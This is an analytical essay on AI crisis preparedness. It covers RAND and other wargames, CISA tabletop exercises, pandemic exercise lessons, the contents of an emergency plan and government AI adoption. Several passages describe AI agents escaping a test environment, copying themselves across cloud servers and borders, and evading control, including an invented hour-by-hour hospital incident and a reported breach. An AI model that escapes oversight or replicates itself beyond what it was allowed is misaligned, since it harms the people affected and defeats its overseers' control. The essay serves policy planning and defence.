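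In games about economic crises, players faced problems that no intelligence agency could solve. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In almost all of them, players warned that AI could replace whole categories of workers faster than unemployment and retraining programmes could respond. They also pointed out that income tax revenue would fall just as people needed more public support. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster might worsen the disruption at home, but the country might lose its economic lead if it slowed down.

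In more than one scenario, players wanted to know quickly who was responsible for an attack, to judge AI models without relying on their developers, and to have working relationships with companies and foreign governments before they needed them. The first two needs depend on tracking AI models and incidents, so the games support the case for building that capacity before a crisis.

### How many games there have been

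The game totals in RAND's reports overlap, so adding them together would overstate the evidence. The report on loss of control is based on 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, that used five scenarios. Two of the scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula, and the other three are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The report on economic disruption also uses Business and Civil Society games, from a period that includes the same months. RAND has also reported separately on six games of Cyber Surprise.

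The games in the seven American reports add up to 85 (4 for Robot Insurgency, 6 each for Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, 10 for Viral Uplift, 7 for Societal Warfare, and 26 each for loss of control and economic disruption). The number of separate games is probably lower, because some may appear in two reports.

Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies, because the same institute designed the games and analysed the results. In each game, its notetakers looked for issues, capabilities and playbooks. A group that spends two hours answering "what would you need?" will normally produce a list of needs. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and had the findings reviewed for accuracy, which adds another step between what players said and what readers see.

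### Games in which the players' moves matter

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, gives players more freedom. Usually two teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain how a turn works:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and decides how to divide its AI research effort.
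2. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others will do. They can keep some choices secret even afterwards.
3. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together, using each team's budget and its scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.
4. The teams' research raises the level of AI in the game, which brings new abilities and new dangers, and the next turn begins.

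A team can therefore discover that its plan fails because a rival has made a different plan. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game lasts four to five hours, and a shortened version still takes about three.

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, based on its *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, players must also negotiate. One participant plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes both helpful and dangerous goals. Other groups can adapt the format to new questions. Sentient Futures, which works on AI and animals, ran the original once and then replaced the scenario with one about animal welfare, in which food companies and campaigners negotiated with governments and AI developers over four rounds.

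*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees defended American transport networks against an AI agent playing China during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Both sides distributed tokens across ten possible targets, and a side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first attacked ports on the West Coast. As the members strengthened their defences, it shifted to the software that schedules cargo, which they had left exposed.

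That exchange showed the members how an attacker can exploit their choices, which a second turn fixed in advance cannot show. But CSIS goes too far in concluding that the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. Nobody knows what Chinese commanders would have done in the same position, and the agent's success partly reflects a scoring rule that CSIS invented.

### Exercises that test working procedures

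In some exercises, people practise their real jobs. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024. The four-hour exercise brought together more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and technology firms, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the exercise aimed to examine how companies respond to an AI security incident and what information they could share with the government.

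CISA then drafted a playbook for such incidents and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Because participants had a draft to work from, they could point to steps that were unclear or that their company could not carry out, whereas Robot Insurgency players could say only that they wanted a plan. This feedback is more useful to an agency that has to write procedures, though it still comes from a discussion and not a real incident.

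In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a broader exercise with the think tank CIGI, spending a full day on possible AI futures. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. The discussion can justify further planning, but it cannot show that those scenarios are likely.

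AI companies also rehearse, though apparently for a different problem, the public and political backlash that would follow an AI catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for it. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They were concentrating on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards.

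An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's account relies largely on unnamed insiders and does not show how well the companies practise stopping their own AI agents. A government would need to know this most, and because the companies rehearse in private, officials would have to ask them or take part to find out.

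Exercises that use live communications carry a small risk of being mistaken for real events. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. It warns that AI tools could repeat the error by summarising an invented event without the label that marks it as fiction. A tabletop discussion with no connection to operational systems carries almost none of this risk.

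### What can a game prove?

The results of a game depend first on who plays. RAND looked for people from offices involved in AI policy or national security, then added others whom its experts and invitees recommended. It deliberately mixed AI specialists with officials who were not technical. But most of the players in Robot Insurgency had never held the kind of job they were acting out:

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Total |
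|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 33 |

Two thirds of the players were analysts, and 11 of the 17 officials sat in a single game. Nine of the 12 people in the third game were junior analysts. Their ideas may be as good as anyone's, but their play is a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave. The players in Intelligence Rising were even less representative of government. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed included people who worked in AI or were training to, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk.

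The designers also decide what kind of crisis the players face. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because its consequences could be so large. Each group learned in the second turn that rogue agents were spreading across the world, so it is not surprising that all of them wanted a way to fight the agents. Similarly, the FlowGPT scenario gave European officials no independent way to assess the model, and they concluded that governments needed one.

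Intelligence Rising's creators designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They observed that, in most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. They find this pattern plausible because regulators have often been slow to deal with new technology, including cars and social media. That history supports their view, but the game adds little evidence because its outcome depends on a rule they wrote.

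Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other biases. The three facilitators whose experience they report helped create the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the article. They had also exchanged ideas for years, so their conclusions were not independent. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and relied on memory or reports to clients for the rest.

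Even when the players are well chosen, their support for a measure is not evidence that it would work. In all four Robot Insurgency games, players considered cooperation with China vital, but they were all playing American officials, so nobody could refuse to cooperate on China's behalf or demand something in return. The players also wanted to be able to identify an attacker quickly, but this does not show that anyone can build that ability.

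There were also too few games to support precise claims. Suppose the four Robot Insurgency groups had been a random sample of the groups RAND might have invited. If all four asked for something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that would ask for it would still run from about 40% to 100%. But the groups were not a random sample, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between games.

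Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed research on wargaming and found that people disagree about what wargames are good for, that the field has no comprehensive account of its methods, and that military universities and think tanks keep much of their knowledge to themselves. These problems make it hard for outsiders to check how closely behaviour in a game resembles behaviour in a crisis.

The review uses Bartels's 2020 classification to explain what different games are suited to. A system exploration game is for drawing out how experts think a problem works, and an innovation game is for finding new options. An alternative conditions game varies the circumstances to show how decisions change, and an evaluation game is for measuring players' actions against a standard. RAND's "Day After" games are used to explore problems and collect ideas. Smith and colleagues describe no standard for scoring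 the players' advice, so their results cannot show that one response was better than another.

### The case for playing anyway

RAND's researchers have a good answer to much of this criticism. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. They argue that games are useful when people do not yet know which factors matter or how they relate. On this view, a game succeeds if it raises a question that officials had not thought to ask.

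Raising a question or identifying a possible gap takes less evidence than making a forecast. If experienced officials in a game try to shut down infected machines and cannot say which agency has a list of them, that one game justifies looking for the list, even if the players are atypical or the scenario is unlikely. Someone can then check whether the list exists, who maintains it and whether the law allows a shutdown. This check is necessary because an analyst who has never worked in government may not know about an existing plan, especially a secret one.

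The defence does not cover every conclusion in RAND's reports. Based on the Societal Warfare games, RAND claims that hostile propaganda succeeds because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. No one took part as a member of the targeted public, so the players could only suggest this explanation. The economic report recommends trials of a shorter working week and a universal basic income. Those may be reasonable ideas, but a two-hour discussion can do little more than put them on the agenda. Officials should judge them on research into employment and public finance.

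The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a limited check of the games against a real event. More than a year earlier, Robot Insurgency players had asked for a quick way to identify an AI agent's owner and to find out whether an attack was accidental. In the real incident, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. The players had identified an important question, although the games had not predicted the event, which killed nobody and began in an American company's tests. One case cannot show how often players identify the right questions.

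A game can also change its players, even if researchers learn nothing new from it. A minister who has struggled to decide whether an invented attack is a national crisis may be quicker to ask for a threshold before a real attack. This benefit is plausible, and Intelligence Rising exists mainly to teach. But measuring it would require testing players before and after the game, preferably against similar people who had spent the same time reading a briefing. Such a test would not show whether a government acts on what its officials learned.

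RAND could get stronger evidence by varying its own games. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities, such as a quick way to identify the attacker, and to ask players to criticise playbooks written in advance. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without a tool for identifying the attacker, it could see whether having that information leads to faster decisions and less disagreement. That would take many more than four games. It would also show only what officials would do with a working tool, and engineers would still have to find out whether they could build one.

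## What must be ready before a crisis?

A game can show officials that they lack a plan, but somebody then has to write one and keep it working. Britain and the United States each rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in the few years before Covid-19, and each found weaknesses that the real pandemic later exposed.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Britain's Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 participants. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, describes how they worked from their usual offices where possible and contacted each other by phone and email, as they would in an emergency. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic that could affect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Ministers took part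 in simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's emergency committee.

The command structure proved sound, but Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capacity were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans. The national strategy dated from 2011 and mentioned some plans or organisations that were out of date or no longer existed. Some procedures were known only to staff who had worked on the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care services could cope. In spring 2020 English hospitals did discharge patients into care homes, often without testing them for Covid-19.

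The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) states that ministers accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus and that officials had "taken forward" actions on each. That phrase could describe finished work or work that had barely begun. Following one recommendation, officials drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in under a week in March 2020. Other work slowed when the government moved emergency planners to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Competing demands had also delayed Cygnus itself, which officials began planning in 2014 and then postponed to deal with Ebola.

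Some people who needed the lessons did not receive them. Public Health England's report is dated July 2017, but the government did not publish it until autumn 2020. According to Peters in *Lloyd*, a news story in a local government magazine, the public inquiry into the pandemic heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local government. Yet local services would have had to carry out much of the response, and eight of the regional forums that coordinate them had taken part in the exercise.

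The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services imagined a new flu virus that spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. In its draft report that October, the department found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, that states did not know how to request supplies, and that the country could not make enough protective equipment at home. The first American case of Covid-19 came three months later, and the same problems returned. American officials had little time to fix them, whereas British officials had had more than three years.

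The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, drew on more than 200 witness statements, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024). It recommended a much simpler system for civil emergencies, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and a single independent body with legal responsibility for preparedness. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the inquiry also said each government should publish its findings within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six. A shared online archive would hold the reports and plans, so that local officials would not have to ask Whitehall for them.

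Cygnus is good evidence that an exercise achieves little unless someone is responsible for the follow-up, but it is weaker evidence of how many lives better follow-up would have saved. It tested the response to a flu pandemic, and its designers did not ask how to stop a disease from spreading widely or how to handle other kinds of pandemic, so a government that had carried out every recommendation would still have lacked a plan for much of what happened in 2020. An AI plan based on a single exercise could have similar gaps.

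### What a usable plan contains

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND make the general case for planning in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025). They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned a president's foreign policy. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly had no plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders, whether optimistic or sceptical about AI, to be ready to adapt to shocks from it this decade.

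Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) make a more detailed proposal in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They tested the US government against three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes control while automating research, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and a freely downloadable model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether officials would detect the threat, pass the warning to the right people (which they call escalation) and respond in time.

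The need to escalate warnings is easy to overlook. A junior official may hear that a model can now do most of an AI company's research and not know whom to tell. A senior official may hear the same thing and miss the danger because faster research sounds like good news. Wasil and colleagues therefore want more technical staff, along with briefings and training for decision makers.

They also want plans that people can use quickly, with simple flowcharts and contact details. Their example is the Department of Transportation's emergency guidebook for accidents with dangerous goods. A firefighter who sees the number 1017 on an overturned tanker can look it up, learn that the tanker carries chlorine and turn to the page on how to respond, all without being a chemist or waiting for one.

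An AI plan of this kind would need at least seven things:

| Element | What officials need in advance |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A description of the events that start the plan, and a person who may start it on incomplete evidence |
| Lead official | One named office, with a deputy and a rule for handing over |
| Legal powers | Draft orders, with the law that supports each one |
| Company contacts | Numbers that someone answers day and night at AI developers and cloud providers |
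| Technical staff | A rota of experts with security clearances and suitable computers |
| Backup communications | A way to talk if email and ordinary phones fail or an intruder is reading them |
| Review | A person responsible for each repair, and a date by which to finish it |

Without a trigger for the plan, officials can spend the first hours arguing about whether they face a crisis, as players did in the European FlowGPT exercises. A low threshold will produce false alarms, which are tolerable if the plan's first step is a conference call but not if it is an order to shut down a data centre. Steps that could do more damage should therefore have higher thresholds.

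Technical experts are scarce in a large emergency. During Cygnus, local groups relied on a few specialists, and Public Health England's staff could cover all the groups taking part. The staff told the evaluators they could not have done this in a real pandemic, when every region would have needed them. An AI crisis would create the same shortage, since the government, the developer and the victims would all want help from the few people who understood the model.

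Backup communications need more attention in an AI plan than they received in the Cygnus flu exercise, where participants depended on phone and email. Unlike a flu virus, an AI agent might attack the phone network or read the messages in which officials discuss how to stop it.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent leaves an American company's test environment on a Friday evening and breaks into hospital computers. The details below are invented, and each step shows what could stop the response to the incident.

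- **Hour 0:** A hospital group in Ohio tells CISA that an intruder is changing its methods faster than staff can block them. The duty officer cannot tell whether AI is responsible. If the trigger requires proof that it is, the plan does not start.
- **Hour 1:** The officer rings every frontier developer and asks it to check its agents. If the only number on file belongs to a lobbyist who has gone home, nobody checks until Monday.
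- **Hour 3:** One company finds that its agent is responsible. Its lawyers hesitate to share the records in case prosecutors use them. Without an existing agreement on how the government may use emergency reports, the lawyers start negotiating one.
- **Hour 4:** CISA wants to wipe the infected machines and restore the hospitals, while the FBI wants to preserve the evidence. If no one is in charge, the dispute goes to the White House.
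- **Hour 6:** The company has shut down its own copies of the agent, but others are running on servers rented from three cloud providers. Two providers suspend the accounts. The third refuses to act without a legal order, because other customers share the machines.
- **Hour 9:** Investigators trace more copies to a data centre in Malaysia. American officials have no authority there and need a Malaysian official who can act at once.
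- **Hour 12:** Government testers begin studying the model to predict what it will do next. If they lack access, clearances or enough chips, they have to rely on the developer's account.
- **Hour 16:** Several hospitals lose their internet phones. If they have no backup, the lead official cannot find out which emergency departments are still open or tell patients where to go.
- **Hour 48:** There have been no new break-ins for a day. The lead official ends the emergency, orders everyone to keep their records and sets a date for the review. Without a rule for ending it, special measures could continue for weeks.

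Small failures early in a crisis could do a lot of damage. If the number of infected hospitals doubled every four hours, a 12-hour delay would leave eight times as many to repair. A wrong phone number, an unsigned agreement and an argument over who is in charge could easily cause such a delay, but all three take little effort to fix beforehand.

The third cloud provider is a harder problem. The FBI could save time by preparing a warrant application in advance, but a judge would still have to consider it. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Lawyers could dispute whether a data centre counts as such a facility and whether an American company's runaway software is a threat of war. Planners can identify this gap in the law before a crisis, but closing it would require Congress to act.

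The gap would be wider in Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, in which an AI system is rapidly improving itself. They want the government to stop the system's development, secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and gather AI and security experts, all within 48 hours. But in describing this response, they identify no law that would let officials order the halt. The response also depends on catching the problem before the system becomes too capable to contain.

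In some emergencies, a response plan can do little. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, or a company has published them, no government can recall every copy. Wasil and colleagues therefore mostly recommend prevention in their second and third scenarios, through stronger security at AI companies and oversight of decisions to publish the most dangerous models. These measures cost far more than a contact list and place a greater burden on companies.

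### What governments have taken up

By late 2026, some of the proposals in *AI Emergency Preparedness* were partly in place. Wasil and colleagues wanted to place government auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host embedded evaluators, but this arrangement falls short of that model because a nuclear inspector works for the regulator and can report a fault without the plant owner's permission.

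The proposed hotline would have staff trained to recognise an AI emergency and pass on the warning. People can already send information through the EU's confidential reporting tool and California's incident reports, but neither requires trained staff to be available at night. Wasil and colleagues also proposed regular interviews with employees of AI companies, perhaps monthly, to pick up concerns that formal tests have not revealed. The European, Californian and New York reporting laws do not require such interviews either. There has been more progress on regular drills, since CISA has tested a draft playbook with AI companies.

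The emergency unit was the most ambitious part of the plan. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president. FAS later proposed a similar coordination hub, which would not direct AI development.

The Trump administration has created a "Super Intelligence Force" that could become such a unit. On 4 October 2026 the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. Clayton's position could give the force access to intelligence and to the president. To run an emergency, it would also need technical staff on duty and clear authority over agencies that do not report to him, which his appointment alone does not provide.

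On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could meet the need that RAND's players identified for a line to Beijing before a crisis, if Beijing answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries already had a phone link. Regular test calls would show whether the AI channel works on an ordinary day, but Beijing might still not answer during a dispute.

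American defence law contains a narrow planning duty. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study systems more advanced than today's, including AGI. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. It covers how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems and what adversaries might do with them, but not who would help hospitals in a crisis.

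Britain would handle an AI emergency through its existing emergency arrangements. COBR can bring ministers together within hours, and UK AISI can supply technical advice. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of communications or health services. These arrangements work for emergencies in general, but they are not a plan for a runaway AI agent. Ministers also cannot use the act to compel a company in California to hand over information.

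Britain has at least made it easier to see whether it acts on the lessons of Covid-19. In a June 2025 update, the UK government (2025) listed its progress on each of the inquiry's first recommendations, which include holding regular exercises and publishing the findings. It has since promised to use a public dashboard to record its progress on 19 more recommendations, which cover decision-making in emergencies. Outsiders had no such way to track progress on the 22 recommendations from Cygnus.

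The EU has the clearest legal power over AI developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall would do little about copies that people had already downloaded, and the procedure suits a dangerous product better than an attack that spreads within hours. For broader planning, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) called for an official report on preparing Europe for AGI, to be presented to the heads of government, ideally within six months. Such a report could assign responsibilities as a step towards a crisis plan, but Europe would still need to write the plan.

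### Will the plan still work when it is needed?

Plans go out of date quickly. Britain's pandemic strategy was five years old at the time of Cygnus, and parts of it were already obsolete. An AI plan would age faster. Clark reported in 2025 that METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would grow about 35-fold in the three years that the UK inquiry allows between pandemic exercises.

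Some parts of a plan go out of date faster than others. Officials will still need to find an AI agent's owner or suspend a rented server after today's models are replaced, so planners can build the plan around such tasks and put the technical details in a short annex. Contact lists go out of date within months, but one official can check fifty numbers by phone in a day. It is harder to keep the work going when planners are moved to another emergency, as they were in Britain for Ebola and Brexit. A legal duty to publish progress would reveal such interruptions but could not prevent them.

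An out-of-date plan can also be worse than none if it gives officials false confidence. Critics of the British response to Covid-19 argue that the government relied too heavily on its flu plan, and Civil Service World reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, regretted the focus on flu. This is a reason to rehearse each plan against an incident it was not written for. If officials using the hospital plan still make sensible decisions when the target is a bank or the culprit is a foreign state, they can trust the plan a little more.

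### Who controls the emergency powers?

The powers that would let officials stop a dangerous AI system could also let them silence a critic's website, seize a rival's company or favour a political ally. Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably go beyond temporary orders and nationalise AI development after a near loss of control. That would put the most powerful AI systems under the government that had declared the emergency.

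Experience with other emergency powers gives the fear some support. The American emergency declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force, because presidents have renewed it every year. Congress can end an emergency, but normally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to overcome a president's veto.

British law makes emergency powers harder to keep. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The Coronavirus Act limited most of its powers to two years and required regular votes on whether to continue them. An AI law could similarly let an official suspend a particular account for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for any extension.

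Supporters of planning argue that a government without prepared powers will improvise them in a crisis, when legislators are frightened and have little time to read bills. Cygnus supports their point about speed, since the earlier draft helped Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act quickly. But members of Parliament had only a few days to examine a long and far-reaching law. A draft that officials keep secret speeds up legislation without protecting the public any better. The main benefit of preparation comes when lawmakers debate and limit the powers before the emergency.

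Writing down a procedure creates no new powers, so a government can prepare most of the plan without this risk. In the hospital example, the contact list, the agreement on emergency reports and the choice of a lead official would all have saved time under existing law. Officials could start on these while legislators debate compulsory shutdowns.

### Are existing emergency plans enough?

Many governments use "all-hazards" planning, which prepares one set of people and procedures for any emergency. Hospitals, for example, need backup power whether a storm or an AI agent has cut the electricity. Separate plans for every danger would soon contradict one another. The US National Preparedness System lists 32 core capabilities. In July 2026 RAND drew on earlier preparations for war and terrorism to argue that much of a country's resilience to AI risk depends on how people deploy AI and on the conditions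 around it. Cities, companies and individuals can contribute to this resilience without a new national AI agency.

Cygnus supports part of this view. The general command structure worked, and new structures might have made the response more confused. But the general structure did not make up for failures in the specific arrangements for a pandemic, such as who would provide social care and how local services would manage the dead.

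The same is likely to be true of AI. Existing emergency managers can find ambulances and generators, but their files may not cover whom to call at a frontier developer, how to suspend a rented cluster or who can interpret an agent's records. Wasil and colleagues noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report omitted AI risks, and suggested adding them to the existing system as a first step. An AI annex to the general plan would fill that gap more cheaply than a separate organisation. It would still have some value if transformative AI never came, because many of its contacts and procedures would help with an ordinary cyberattack on a cloud provider.

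An annex leaves AI incidents to all-hazards agencies, which mostly deal with emergencies that stay within a region or unfold over days. Their staff may treat an AI incident as an unusual computer failure. If an agent can copy itself across borders in minutes, people who understand the difference need to make the first decisions. The government therefore needs a few AI specialists on call even if it never creates an emergency unit, and they have to practise with the emergency managers before a crisis.

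## What do officials learn by using AI?

Specialists can advise the government in an AI emergency, but ministers and senior officials still have to judge the advice. One proposed way to prepare them is for the government to use AI in its own work. Officials who use it every week might see what it does well and where it fails, while their agencies learn to buy, secure and supervise it.

This argument is separate from the usual claim that AI saves time, because how much officials learn from using an assistant need not depend on how much time it saves them.

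### The case for starting early

Lizka Vaintrob (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, makes the case most fully in *The AI Adoption Gap*. She starts from the concern that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI. At the time, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. She blames the gap on a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, heavy legal requirements, and a culture that offers little reward for trying something new.

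Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use more of it. AI also improves at an accelerating rate, so a government that stays a fixed time behind falls further behind in capability. If its models are always 14 months old and METR's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, they can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the best models can. When the best models can handle one-hour tasks, the government's can handle 15-minute tasks, a difference of 45 minutes. When the best models can handle 16-hour tasks, the difference is 12 hours.

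The ratio stays at four to one throughout, so how much the delay matters depends on the work. An agency that wants AI to summarise letters may lose nothing by using an old model, but one that has to check a frontier developer's work may need a model as good as the developer's.

Vaintrob argues that governments should adopt AI early. One reason is that AI could bring dangers too fast and too technical for a government working at its present speed to handle. With better tools, the export-control bureau BIS could watch for violations automatically, and NIST could test new models faster. Another is that elected institutions could lose influence to groups that use AI better, including the companies that supply it. Power could also shift inside government, as agencies that use AI take over work from those that do not.

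Her third reason depends most on learning. Pressure to automate will keep growing, so an agency that holds back now may have to adopt AI suddenly after a crisis or a conspicuous failure. It would then have little time for testing, few experienced staff and less bargaining power with suppliers. The systems would also be more capable by then, so mistakes could do more harm. An agency that starts early can make its mistakes with weaker systems and use what it learns to build safeguards.

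That reasoning is plausible, but it does not measure what early adopters learn. Vaintrob also acknowledges that adoption has its own risks, including dependence on suppliers, weaker security and misuse, and that regular use might make officials too comfortable with automation.

### What Vaintrob would have governments do

Vaintrob thinks it is a mistake to ask whether government should adopt AI faster or more slowly, because nobody controls the pace across every agency. She prefers to weigh particular measures, which she sorts into three groups:

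- **Measures that help both adoption and safety.** The government would hire more technical staff at competitive salaries, let agencies reuse one another's security approvals, organise its data better and build closed environments for testing AI agents.
- **Measures that mainly reduce risk.** Agencies would test AI before using it where mistakes are serious, automate safety checks and keep backup systems with staff who can take over. Vaintrob wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.
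- **Measures that mainly speed up adoption.** Reformers would concentrate on agencies such as NIST, CISA, the Treasury and the State Department, help each find its most valuable uses, and make sure they could still get frontier models in an emergency.

The first group contains the best candidates for no-regret measures, since well-organised data and faster purchasing are useful even without AI. But they cost money. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2024 discussion among officials, companies and academics. Several participants argued that the government would save money with AI only if it first invested in staff, training and well-organised data.

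Vaintrob also wants people outside the federal government to prepare for two scenarios in which it adopts AI badly. One is "state capacity collapse", in which the government becomes largely ineffective, or so weak that others can exploit it. She suggests preparing substitutes, such as independent auditors who can work without government support, AI governance bodies in countries like Britain or the Netherlands, and safety rules agreed directly with AI companies.

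In the other scenario, the government adopts advanced AI in a rush after a crisis or a sudden change of priorities. Vaintrob suggests recruiting teams of experts who could join agencies at short notice, and giving them tested tools, training courses for officials and a list of the most dangerous ways a hurried rollout could fail. Most of this would be wasted if the rush never happened, so it is low-regret at best.

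### How far has adoption come?

American public employees have caught up with private ones by one measure. Christos Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, gives figures from the polling company Gallup for the last quarter of 2025:

| Use of AI at work | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Less often, but at least a few times a year | 22% | 16% |
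| Any use | 43% | 41% |

Only 17% of public employees used AI at all in mid-2023. Comparing them with other employees makes the government look better than it should, because more of its employees do office work, where AI is most common. Use has since grown across the economy. By February 2026, half of American employees used AI at work, and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

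In a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, over 70% said they used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively, according to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026). Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the lists of AI uses that US agencies publish. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Agencies with at least 15,000 employees averaged 211 uses each, while those with fewer than 1,000 averaged five. The totals are rough, since some offices counted ordinary statistical software as AI and others did not. The Defense Department, which Vaintrob says has accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, does not have to report its uses.

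The number of AI specialists has not kept pace. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of them mentioned AI skills. There were 318 such advertisements in 2024. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. It also dismissed many recent recruits during its staff cuts, although nobody knows how many were AI specialists.

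Small agencies can now share tools instead of building their own. USAi gives US federal agencies a common platform for trying AI models, and the General Services Administration negotiates software prices for the whole government under the OneGov strategy. The State Department has its own assistant, StateChat. British departments have relied heavily on Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can draft, summarise and search. The UK government has also developed a set of tools called Humphrey, including one for sorting responses to public consultations.

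### Access, frequent use and changed work

Organisations use "adoption" to mean access to AI, frequent use of it or a change in how people work, so the three are easy to confuse. An official who has a licence may rarely use AI, and may work no differently than before.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 British officials received Copilot licences in autumn 2024. About 80% of them were "active users" for most of the trial, though asking Copilot a single question in 30 days was enough to count as active. The share of licence holders using Copilot in Excel never rose above 23%.

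Managers seem to influence whether occasional use of AI becomes frequent. Makridis reports that, in American public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those whose managers gave little support. Some of that gap may exist because managers encourage AI use in jobs where it is already useful. Many employees with access to AI don't use it because they can't see how it applies to their work.

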